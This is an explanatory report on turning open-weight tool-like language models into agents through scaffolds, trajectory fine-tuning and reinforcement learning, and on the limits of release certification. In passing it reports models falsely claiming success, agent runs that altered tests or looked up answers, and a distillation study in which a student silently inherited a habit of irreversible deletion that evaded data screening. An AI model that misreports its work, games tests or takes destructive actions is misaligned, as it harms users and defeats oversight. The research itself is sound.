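# Turning Open-Weight Tool Models into Agents by Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning

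## What is a tool-like model, and what would certifying one at release mean?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Many such language models work as tools, meaning that a person asks, the model answers, and the person decides what to do next. An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing an action and using its result to choose the next one. Converting a released tool-like model into an agent takes further training, a surrounding program that carries out the model's actions, or both. Because the parameters are public, people other than the developer can do this.

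Some proposals for governing AI would restrict autonomous agents and leave tools largely free, so somebody has to judge which models are which. For an open-weight model, the natural time to do this is at release, because afterwards the developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them. In this report, "release certification" means a finding, made at release, that a model is a tool and not an agent.

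### One bug, from text predictor to agent

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that a training program repeatedly adjusts to improve a score. What the score measures largely determines what the model becomes good at (Aguirre, 2025, *Keep the Future Human*).

Suppose a user of an open-source calendar library reports that its function for counting the days between two dates comes out a day short whenever the range includes 29 February. In the first stage of training, a developer trains a network only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The resulting base model, given the bug report, continues with whatever tends to follow bug reports on the web. That may be a corrected function, but it could as easily be a second user with the same complaint or a maintainer asking which version the first user has installed.

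Post-training is all training after that first stage. Typically the developer first trains the model to reproduce good answers to sample requests, which is called supervised fine-tuning. People then compare the model's answers, and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. This second step is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The resulting instruction-tuned model will, on request, return a corrected function and explain the leap-year mistake. The programmer still has to find the right file, paste in the code, apply the change, run the tests, and come back with the error message when one fails. A tool-like model is one that is used in this way and is good for little else.

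For an agent, someone writes a scaffold, the program around the model that offers it tools, carries out its actions and returns the results. The scaffold gives the model the bug report and a list of allowed actions, such as searching files, editing them and running commands. The model first outputs a search for the function's name, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then outputs a request to open the file, a short script that reproduces the error, an edit, and a command to run the tests. One test fails because another function had been compensating for the missing day. The model makes a second edit, the tests pass, and it submits its patch. The whole attempt is a rollout, and the ordered record of its reasoning, actions and observations is a trajectory.

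Trajectories can serve as training examples, and so can fresh attempts if something can score them. An environment packages a task, a place to act in and a way of scoring the outcome, so that a model can train on its own attempts. Here it would be a copy of the library from before the repair, the user's report, and a set of tests that the old code fails and a correct fix passes.

The usual benchmark for such agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues scored by the share that an agent resolves. It has lost much of its standing as a measure of the strongest models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit which found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that more than half had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities,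 rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Studies of agent training still commonly report it. These faults matter less when comparing one model before and after training than when ranking the strongest models, though memorised problems could inflate both the before and after scores.

The point on this path where agency begins is less obvious than the example suggests. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that it comes well before the scaffold. They say that a model that only predicts human text has no goals, and that instruction tuning and training on human preferences together typically supply them. They add that even the untuned model can serve a goal if a scaffold keeps asking it, in effect, what a person with that goal would do next. How far a scaffold alone can take a model is an empirical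 question. But if they are right, being a tool is a matter of degree, and the ordinary chat model is already some way toward being an agent.

### Proposals that make agency the thing to restrict

Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He focuses on the combination because it makes humans so effective and would let a machine replace a person outright. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he worries little about systems with only one of the properties, such as an auction-bidding program (autonomy), a small language model (generality)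 or AlphaGo (intelligence, but only at Go). He considers systems with two of them more useful but riskier, and thinks they need real effort to manage.

He argues that stopping at tools would sacrifice little. Physics, for example, already has physicists, who would do more with better instruments. He grants that some cures would come later and calls this a real drawback, but he thinks the choice clearly favors waiting, because a society that rushes to AGI may get no second attempt and can still build it later, once somebody shows how to do so safely.

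For Aguirre, a tool must be controllable in a strict sense, with people central to what the system does and making the key decisions. Wherever it acts on its own, there must be a guarantee limiting the scope of its action, with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Governments would require extensive guarantees of this kind for the most dangerous systems, both before development and before deployment. He would also cap the computing power used for training and operation, and hold developers strictly liable for systems with all three properties, with safe harbours for those who build more limited ones. A regulator would therefore judge the system, or a court would after an accident.

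He writes that if developers release powerful systems for anyone to modify, built-in safety measures are likely removable. He therefore wants strong restrictions on what they may publish, comparable to those on details of nuclear and explosive technology. That passage addresses the removal of safeguards, but his scheme is weaker against conversion, which adds autonomy to a model. He puts small language models in his least troubling class, yet people have carried out most of the measured conversions on models of modest size. Once such a model has autonomy, it has two of the three properties in his scheme. A cap on computing power would not prevent that unless conversion needed a great deal of it.

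Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and his co-authors would change what developers build. In their 2025 paper, they divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and claim that the dangers they describe require all three. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, sharply limits the affordances and is supposed to have no goals. It consists of a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. It keeps no memory between questions. Given the calendar bug, it would estimate how likely a given patch is to work or to break something else, but would not edit anything itself. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agentic scaffold that proposes deploying a patch and a non-agentic predictor that forecasts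 the consequences.

A follow-up by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gives the idea a semi-formal safety argument, and its steps show what the assurance attaches to. The authors call a predictor dangerous if putting it to use, behind a guardrail that withholds risky answers, would raise the odds of some specified harm above a threshold that the designer sets. They sort all possible predictors into bands of roughly equal training loss, that is, of roughly equal error on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the weights are random. Let C be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then at every step of training

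probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof is short because the bound holds in each band and therefore for their average. The argument depends on C and R being small. R should be small because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. The paper gives the example of a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 10,000 separate misjudgements, each with a chance of one in a hundred. If the errors were independent, the probability of all of them would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000. This figure illustrates the scale, and the paper does not assume independence. C should be small because the training is "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers in the world, so nothing steers it towards the rare dangerous cases.

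Anyone who downloads the weights can break that last condition. Rewarding the model each time its patch passes the tests, for example, trains it on the consequences of its outputs, which removes the reason to expect a small C. A downloader can also leave out the guardrail, because it is a separate part of the system. The assurance therefore covers only a model produced by one training process and used with its guardrail. A certifier who relied on it would have to examine the training before release, and even then could not calculate the bound, because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, neither quantity is directly computable in practice. Tests alone cannot establish that R is small, though they can refute that claim.

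In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers with outside software, and feeding back the results. Their remedies are technical guardrails, security around the system's use, and law. The first two work only when someone accountable is running the system, a condition that publishing the weights gives up. The 2026 paper puts human misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds outside its scope, and its list of exclusions does not mention further training by outsiders. It also specifies important parts of the training pipeline only as requirements, so the only evidence on how hard it would be to convert such a model into an agent comes from ordinary language models.

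*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, contains the proposal closest to a certificate in the everyday sense. It separates agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, from autonomy, the extent to which a developer has designed a system to operate without its user. An agent that runs unattended all day with only a calculator has low agency and high autonomy. The essay names its five levels of autonomy after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. At the lowest level, the calendar library's maintainer does the work and accepts or rejects code the agent suggests. At the fourth, the agent finds and repairs the fault, then waits for her approval before the change goes in. At the fifth, it needs no approval, and she can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

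An autonomy certificate would set the highest level of autonomy permitted for one agent, meaning a specific model with specific prompts and tools in a specific environment. The developer would submit a working copy and an "autonomy case", the evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. A third party would run private tests and issue the certificate. The essay's candidates for this role include the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The certificate would stay with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. A new tool or environment could invalidate it, and the developer would then repeat the procedure, more quickly if the change was minor.

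The suggested test begins with the agent working alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level five. If it falls short, a standby user gives more help in each round until it succeeds, and the help it needed determines the level. This seems to conflict with the essay's claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, because the result depends on how hard the tasks are and how good the agent is at them. Training that only made the agent better at fixing bugs could raise its measured level without changing its design.

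The essay does not discuss open weights or changes made by outsiders. Its renewal rule puts the duty on the developer who holds the certificate. A person who downloads the model, trains it further and puts it in a new scaffold has built a different agent that was never certified, while the original certificate stays valid for the original agent. That outcome is coherent where other parties refuse to deal with uncertified agents, but when someone runs the agent on their own machine, there is no other party to refuse.

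### The file and what becomes of it

None of these proposals was written to certify a published file of weights. Applying one to an open-weight model means that an evaluator tests the weights on one day, with prompts and a scaffold she has chosen, and reports that the model answers questions competently but loses track of its task when working on its own. Her report may be accurate, but it describes only the weights as published, and anyone can modify them.

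The certifier could try the harder task of estimating what a person could turn the model into with a stated amount of money, computing power, data and skill. The certificate would then be a forecast, only as reliable as its assumptions about those resources. The law can also place duties on people who modify models, but authorities can enforce them only if they can identify those people.

The value of a release certificate therefore depends on how hard it is to turn the model into an agent. If that takes a large laboratory months of work, few groups can do it and a regulator can know who they are. If a graduate student can do it with a rented machine and a public collection of trajectories, the certificate describes only the model as released. Most of the relevant measurements come from software engineering tasks, and from models with 8 to 72 billion parameters that their developers had already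 given some training in tool use. Much larger models, or models whose developers deliberately kept them from learning to act, may behave differently.

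## Does agency sit in the weights or in the program around them?

Model weights do nothing until a program loads them, sends them text and receives text back. Whether the result is a tool or an agent can depend on what that program does with the reply. A chat program displays the reply, while a scaffold searches it for an action to carry out.

In the calendar example, the scaffold's prompt must also state the format for requesting an action, so that the scaffold can separate the request from the model's reasoning and run it. After each result, the scaffold calls the model again until the model outputs a request to submit, the attempt reaches its step limit, or the scaffold detects that the model keeps repeating the same action.

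The weights don't change during an attempt, and the model keeps nothing between calls, so it can use only what the scaffold passes back. If a long attempt outgrows the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), the scaffold must discard or condense part of the record.

### A chess grader that plays chess

Suppose a developer trains a network to grade chess moves. It takes a position and a candidate move and outputs a number for the move's quality, which makes it a classifier, like a spam filter. Someone else then writes a few lines of code that list the legal moves, grade each one with the network, and play the highest-graded. The combination plays chess, perhaps very well, with the same weights as before, and the only change is that the network's outputs are now used to choose moves.

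Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the boundary in the same place, in a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. To him, a tool calculates which action would best serve some aim and summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. He found this reassuring because programmers can almost always stop at the summary. It is less reassuring when the weights are published, because whoever writes the surrounding program decides whether it also acts.

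The weights in the chess example can still differ, depending on how the developer trained them. If she trained the grader to match the opinions of chess masters, it outputs the same grade whether or not anyone is going to play the move. If she let the network play thousands of games and rewarded it for winning, training favoured outputs that led to wins, including against opponents who were trying to prevent them. Training on outcomes over long sequences of actions makes a system more likely to act as if it had aims of its own. This difference in the weights matters to anyone worried about an AI system escaping its operator's control. It matters much less to a certifier worried about the operator, because the operator can supply the aim himself.

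Bengio and colleagues consider it misuse to wrap their Scientist AI in a program that makes it an agent, and warn that doing so could still end in a loss of human control. Their account of agency also places part of it outside the weights, because affordances depend on a system's situation. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances. On that account, a scaffold can supply the affordances and a user the goal, so only intelligence has to come from the weights.

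### Will people wrap the tools?

Gwern thinks competition will push owners of tool models to turn them into agents, because people are slow and keeping one in the loop limits what a better machine can achieve. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, removing all the other delay only doubles its speed. The better the machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing the overseer.

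Gwern's other reason is that acting improves a system's knowledge as well as its results, because the system can choose which data to examine and test its own guesses. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can decline to act whenever acting would not help. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting helps, and he concedes that agents are harder to build and can need far more computation to train.

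In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) compares large language models to a forklift, which lets its driver lift more than a champion strongwoman but has no aims of its own. He argues that the comparison fits because developers spend the vast majority of the computing power on training the models to continue text. An agent built on such a model would get most of its intelligence from a part that is not an agent and that many other agents can use too. Barak therefore expects many agents with competing aims rather than a single dominant one, which he says might not be safer.

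The two positions are compatible. Barak grants that people can turn such a model into an agent by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or prompting, and he never claims that they won't. His view is the worse of the two for a release certificate, because if text prediction supplies nearly all of the capability, a downloader has little left to add.

### The same weights under different programs

Evaluators can measure the program's contribution by changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed. One of the largest effects comes from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, whose weights are not public. The non-profit ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out, and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under the Standard harness (another word for scaffold), the model carries forward only the notes it chooses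 to keep. Under the Provider Adapter harness, its hidden reasoning is also kept between requests, and the program condenses long histories. Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter.

Those two scores come from different reasoning settings. With both at the maximum, they were 62.7% and 98.6%. At the low setting they were 17.5% and 98.0%, so a certifier who had only the Standard result there would have badly misjudged the model.

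OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the official scaffold removed something the model had learned to use. In these cases, the program restored a trained agent's memory rather than turning a tool into an agent.

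The scaffold's effect on open-weight models can be very small. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three of these models on 642 software tasks under three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent is about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add special tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3 solved between 95.6% and 96.6% of the tasks, Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%, and Inkling between 84.1% and 91.6%. The choice of scaffold explained about 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

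GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored so close to the maximum that no scaffold could have helped them much. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 under Pi and 32 under OpenCode. All three scaffolds supply a working loop, without which none of the models could have run a test or edited a file. The comparison shows that a strong model can manage with a very plain program, so someone who downloads one needs little skill to write that program.

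The program matters far more for very small models than for larger ones. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, tested four open models on 18 office, research and coding tasks under their own scaffold and three others. Their smallest model, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about two billion parameters, scored 0.821 out of 1 under Mingbird and 0.271 under the best of the other three. With a 35-billion-parameter model, Mingbird's lead over the best rival was 0.05, too small to distinguish from chance. Wang and Huang wrote both the tasks and the winning scaffold, so the large gap may overstate Mingbird's advantage, though Mingbird also scored highest with a second small model from another family.

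How closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models also depends on the benchmark. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) gives estimates from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the lower one is very uncertain. A certifier who tests under a single scaffold may therefore learn as much about the scaffold as about the weights.

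### What the program cannot supply

None of these models was a pure text predictor, so their results can't show how far a scaffold alone would take one. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, came closer to testing this by running six open base models as agents without changing any weights. Base models often produce malformed output in ordinary scaffolds because they haven't been trained on the chat and tool formats those scaffolds use. The researchers instead wrote each attempt as a structured log for the model to continue. They began the log with the first few steps of a run by an instruction-tuned model, after checking that those steps did not reveal the fix.

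Using the same scaffold, the base models solved between 7.1% and 37.7% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt. These scores are substantial for models without post-training, but the models were unreliable. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, one of the weakest, solved 24% of the issues at least once in eight attempts but none of them all eight times. Some models submitted before editing any file, and others kept repeating the same action. The scaffold gave one hint when either fault occurred and ended the run if that fault happened again.

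Wang and Huang found similar faults in small models that do have post-training. Under the three rival scaffolds, the models usually failed by abandoning the task. Under one of those scaffolds, the model made no tool call in 21 of 72 runs. With the smallest model, 53 of 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although the budget was at least 90 minutes. Models also reported success when the required file did not exist.

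A program can make up for some of this. Mingbird inspects the working directory and rejects the model's claim to be finished if its checks fail. Switching off five of its six interventions at that stage cut the average score from 0.861 to 0.710 on a fresh set of tasks. Telling the model in the prompt to check its own work did not close the gap between Mingbird and the other scaffolds. But some of Mingbird's features depend on the model's output. One hands parts of a job to helper agents once the model has written a plan with at least four outstanding items. In six trials, the smallest model wrote short, generic plans, and the feature never ran.

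Post-training addresses the same faults by changing the weights, so that the model itself produces valid actions and keeps working until the task is done.

### Many open models have already practised

Experiments on conversion usually start from a released model and treat it as the tool-like starting point. For recent models this is often wrong. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings et al., 2026) describes midtraining, a stage between the bulk of the initial training and the fine-tuning that produces a chat model, and lists Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5 and Kimi-Dev among the models that went through this stage. Its recipe for NVIDIA's Nemotron models includes about 39 billion tokens from more than a million agent trajectories. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a similar stage, for which the developers ran an agent on more than a million synthetic tasks and kept the valid,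 complete trajectories.

Pretraining data could also include agent transcripts that people post online. So far this seems a minor source, since Singhal and colleagues report that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions. Developers mostly add the transcripts on purpose, sometimes while training what they will call a base model.

Qin and colleagues tested successive versions of their own base model during one training run. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10.2% to 27.3% over the stage in which they first added trajectory-like data. They also quadrupled the length of the training texts at that stage, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the data. Among published base models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 34% of the issues in the same test, and its slightly smaller predecessor solved 7%. One explanation may be that the newer model trained on more agent material,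 though the test can't confirm it.

This prior training distorts the measured cost of turning a tool into an agent. Suppose a student downloads a model that resolves 20% of the issues in a benchmark, trains it on a few thousand trajectories, and reaches 45%. If the developer had already trained the model on a million agent runs, she has paid for only the last part of the work, and the same money would buy less improvement in a model without that training. Singhal and colleagues cite evidence of this from Kimi-Dev, whose developers found that a model with midtraining needed far fewer fine-tuning tokens than the raw base model to reach the same performance as an agent. The student's 25-point gain also understates the total effect of agent training, because her starting score already includes part of it.

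In the NVIDIA experiments, Singhal and colleagues also gave copies of a 30-billion-parameter base model the same fine-tuning, with and without midtraining. After 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning, the copy without midtraining resolved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 60.5% for a copy midtrained without agent trajectories and 63.5% for one midtrained on the full mixture. The copy without midtraining had already reached 57.1% after 33 billion tokens. A model with almost no agent data in its past can therefore become a capable software agent, at least at this size and with that much fine-tuning. But at the average length of NVIDIA's trajectories, 33 billion tokens would be more than 800,000 agent runs, far more than the student in the example could easily collect.

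## How does training on recorded agent runs change a model?

A scaffold can only partly make up for a model that abandons tasks or repeats itself. Supervised fine-tuning on trajectories, which are records of an agent at work, works on those habits directly. It adjusts the model's weights until the model reproduces the trajectories token by token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The trajectories usually come from a stronger model, called the teacher, that the trainer runs in a scaffold on thousands of tasks. The weaker model that learns from them is the student. Trainers can also use trajectories that research groups now publish in sets of more than 200,000.

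### From a log to a training example

To turn the calendar repair into training text, a conversion program writes its trajectory out in order as one long text and labels each stretch by its source. The program that *AgentTune* (2026) describes then assigns weights. The agent's reasoning gets 1. Its tool calls get 2, because a malformed call does more harm than imprecise prose. Whatever the tools returned gets 0. Training lowers the sum

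loss = − Σ w × log p

Here p is the probability the model gives each token after reading everything before it, and w is the weight of the message that contains the token. Tokens with weight 0 add nothing to the sum, but the model still reads them. The model therefore learns which edit to make after a particular test failure, but doesn't learn to write test failures.

Most recipes leave tool outputs out of the training loss, including the one in *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which uses 30,395 demonstrations. A model trained to predict tool outputs would learn to make them up. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a web agent trained this way would invent page contents and confirmation screens instead of opening the page. The loss would still fall smoothly, so the trainer would get no warning. *AgentMath* (2025) gives a second reason for leaving out tool outputs: to keep the model from memorising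 what a code interpreter printed.

Some researchers think that training only on an agent's actions discards useful information. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) proposes training on terminal outputs too, with the same weight as actions. It argues that training on actions alone strengthens the one command the teacher chose and may overwrite what the model already knew about the effects of other commands. *ACC* (2026) points out that each step trains the model only to choose its next action or give the final answer, so nothing directly trains it to combine evidence from many earlier steps. Both papers propose improvements to the usual method, and neither implies that it fails.

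Training on recorded agent runs changes a model's style first. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model with seven billion parameters. An adapter is a small file of added parameters that changes a model's behaviour without replacing its weights. Before training, the model responded to a bug report with a formatted report. After training on 500 runs, its reply began like those of the recorded agents, with a statement that it would first look into the problem. It also mentioned the right files more often (68%, up from 57%), though training on 1,000 runs brought no further gain on that measure. After 2,000 runs, about a third of its first replies contained an edit or a shell command within the 300 tokens Han allowed, compared with under 1% after 1,000.

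The exact format of a tool call was much harder to learn. None of Han's 16 trained versions produced a well-formed call in the required format. Han attributes this to the format's rarity in the data, where it appears in at most 3% of the agent's turns. The double weight in *AgentTune* is meant to address the same problem. Someone who downloads a model can also work around it with software that lets the model output only valid calls.

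Recorded runs also show an agent reproducing an error before editing, running the tests afterwards and continuing after a failure. Studies rarely score these habits separately and instead report the share of issues the student model solves, which reflects all of them together.

### SERA's two runs

The most detailed public study of the method is *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers wanted to remove the most cumbersome part of earlier recipes, the test suites that check whether each recorded run solved its task. Their method instead has the teacher model do the same task twice.

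In the first run, the teacher receives a codebase, the name of one of its functions, and a statement that the function has some kind of bug, drawn from a list of 51 kinds. There need not be such a bug. The teacher explores from that function and makes some change, often a tidier piece of code or better documentation. This yields a trajectory, T1, and a patch, P1. The teacher next writes up the change as a pull request, the document with which a programmer proposes a change to a project. In the second run, the teacher sees only that description and the original code, and tries to make the same change again. This yields T2 and P2. The researchers then compare the patches line by line:

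r = |P2 ∩ P1| / |P1|

This is recall, the share of the first patch's lines that reappear in the second. If the first patch changed four lines, and the second contains three of them plus two others, r is 0.75, because extra lines don't lower r. Shen and colleagues call a run with r = 1 hard-verified, one with r between 0 and 1 soft-verified, and one with r = 0 unverified. Calculating r requires no tests, so the method works on any repository.

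They applied it to every function in 121 codebases. Their best model was a Qwen3-32B student trained on about 25,000 second-run trajectories from GLM-4.6, an open-weight teacher with 357 billion parameters. Training raised the student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 24.4% to 49.5% with a context window of about 32,000 tokens, at a cost of thousands of dollars. With twice the window, the student reached 54.2%. GLM-4.6 itself scored 60.8% with the shorter window.

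Two choices probably inflated the result. The team chose Qwen3-32B partly because it was already good at calling tools, and the teacher wrote its pull requests in the format of examples from SWE-bench Verified. Shen and colleagues say the training data contain nothing about the benchmark's own issues or fixes, but familiarity with the format may still have helped the model.

The first few hundred trajectories raised the score far more per trajectory than later ones did. With a smaller teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, the student scored 33.5% after 400 trajectories, 38.9% after 1,500, 44.0% after 7,400 and 46.6% after 16,000. The first 400 added nine points to the student's release-day score, and the next 15,600 added another thirteen, or about two and a half points for each doubling.

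The team then tested whether checking the runs improved training. They trained copies of the student on sets of up to 7,400 second-run trajectories that met different thresholds for r, and found no significant difference. Trajectories that had passed no check trained the student about as well as those in which the teacher had reproduced every line, and so did first-run trajectories, which had not been checked. The statistical test gave p = 0.066, close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and three random seeds per condition could hide a small advantage, but all the scores were within three points of each other.

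Shen and colleagues suggest that a student model at this stage is mainly learning to navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit, and that a run can demonstrate both skills even when its patch is wrong. They expect correct code to matter more once a model has those skills, but they could not test this at their scale.

The teacher's written reasoning mattered far more than correctness. Removing it from 4,200 trajectories, leaving only the tool calls, cut the student's score from 41.0% to 23.0%, slightly below its score before training. This may protect closed models a little from being copied, because companies often hide their models' full reasoning. In the same pipeline, with similar numbers of trajectories, a student taught by Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30.0% and one taught by GLM-4.5-Air scored 38.5%, although the two teachers score about the same as agents. But open-weight teachers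 show their full reasoning, and the best results in these experiments came from one.

### Matching the teacher on one codebase

To imitate a company that wants an agent specialized in its own code, Shen and colleagues generated data from Django, a web framework that accounts for 231 of the benchmark's 500 issues. After training on 8,000 Django trajectories, the student solved 52.2% of those issues, compared with 51.2% for its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air. Training on 16,000 trajectories from other codebases was not enough to match the teacher on those issues. The student also matched the teacher on Sympy, a mathematics library, but not on Sphinx, a documentation tool.

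The claim that a student can equal its teacher is weaker than these figures make it look. Shen and colleagues put it in their low-confidence category because the error bars overlap. For each codebase, they also tested three ways of filtering the data on the same issues and reported the best score. Without a filter, the Django student solved 49.9%. With a context window of 64,000 tokens, the teacher did better on all three codebases. Qwen's developers probably used these public codebases in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with private code. The evidence that Django data beat general data for Django issues is much stronger.

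SERA also carried over behaviors from the scaffold that produced its training data. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, it tried to call a submit tool that didn't exist there. Small differences in how a scaffold formats its results could also send it into a loop of rechecking edits it had already made correctly. The team wrote a program to translate between SERA and Claude Code.

### More runs or better runs

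The method also works on models that, unlike Qwen3-32B, are nearly useless as agents before training. *SWE-Dev* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher and raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.2% to 18.0% on SWE-bench Verified. It raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 6.6% to 36.6%, though 2.6 points of the gain came from letting the trained agent take 75 steps instead of 30. Its seven-billion-parameter model reached 13.0% with 574 training trajectories and 22.8% with 16,639, a gain of about two points per doubling of the data, close to SERA's rate.

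Wang and colleagues did find that checking helped. They report that 1,000 trajectories with correct patches trained a model better than a larger unfiltered set. In a cleaner comparison, they started with a model that solved 13.6% of the issues. Training on 900 correct trajectories raised this to 15.9%, and training on 900 random ones raised it to 14.7%. This advantage of about one point is no larger than the typical variation between seeds in SERA's experiments, so the two studies may not disagree.

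NVIDIA has since published a much larger collection. In *OPEN-SWE-TRACES*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) ran two teacher models in two scaffolds on about 20,000 real code changes in nine programming languages and kept 207,489 trajectories. They discarded runs that hit the step limit, altered the tests or looked up the answer in the project's history, but kept other failed runs. They count 65,244 trajectories that solved the task, which is 31%, but report a pass rate of about 40.6%.

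Their best model solved 61.7% of SWE-bench Verified and 36.8% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks. It was trained from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which was already specialised for coding and scored 51.6% and 28.4% before this training. Two general-purpose models of the same size and family improved more. Each solved 22.0% of SWE-bench Verified before training on part of the collection and between 52% and 56% afterwards. These scores are not directly comparable with SERA's because this evaluation allowed a context window eight times as long.

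Training on failed runs as well as successful ones raised scores in every comparison, by two to three points on SWE-bench Verified and about seven on a benchmark in other languages. This shows that failed runs are worth keeping, but not that each is as useful as a successful one, because the full collection is about three times the size of the successful part. Moving a trained model to the other scaffold lowered its SWE-bench Verified score by one to four points.

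It is less clear how far the skill spreads beyond the training tasks. Training on Python runs alone raised the score in other languages from 33.5% to 43.1% when the model worked without written reasoning, but left it at 33.2% when it reasoned. All these benchmarks concern software, and none of the three studies tested whether the same trajectories would make a model better at other tasks, such as booking travel or running a business.

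Han's adapter study compares the quantity and quality of training runs most directly. Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 runs cut the loss on held-out runs by about 12.7%. Han also scored runs for quality, favoring few repeated errors, few steps, varied actions and use of tool results. Training on the best runs instead of random ones lowered the loss by less than 1% at 500 and 1,000 runs, and by 3.6% at 2,000. Han takes the last figure as a sign that selection matters more as the data grow, but the held-out runs in that comparison were the top tenth by the same quality score. On randomly chosen held-out runs, the model trained on the best 2,000 did no better than the one trained on a random 2,000.

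Han measured loss because an untrained model of that size solves almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues' result with 574 trajectories suggests that Han might have been able to count solved tasks. Han's study covers one small model and one source of trajectories, and lower loss may not mean more solved issues.

The big differences in quality in these studies came from how complete the record was. Leaving out the reasoning lowered the score of SERA's student by 18 points. The team also compared ways of choosing 3,000 trajectories from runs that had to be cut to fit the student's context window. Choosing at random gave 37.5%, while choosing the runs that lost the least gave 43.0%, a gain about as large as doubling the data twice. Someone converting a model therefore needs many nearly whole logs from a teacher that writes out its reasoning, but most of the teacher's patches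 don't have to work.

### Habits that come with the skill

A student may also acquire behaviour that the trainer never intended to teach. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) deliberately trained a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to favour deletion, using 150 examples in which deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as listing files or producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns for "delete", "purge" and similar words, then trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest.

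The researchers then put the student in a simulated environment where its tool calls took effect. It irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Some of the increase could have come from the style of the plans, which were terse and went straight to an action, so the researchers also trained a control student. Its teacher had seen the same 150 tasks with a reversible action in place of each deletion. The control student irreversibly destroyed something in 11.2% of its attempts, which leaves a gap of almost 23 percentage points that style does not explain.

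Reading the data or running a standard capability test would not have revealed the problem. A language model screening for destructive intent removed one of 1,200 plans, and the effect did not shrink. The student's scores on general knowledge, science and arithmetic stayed close to the original model's. The student mostly followed explicit instructions not to destroy things, so the habit showed when the instructions left the choice open.

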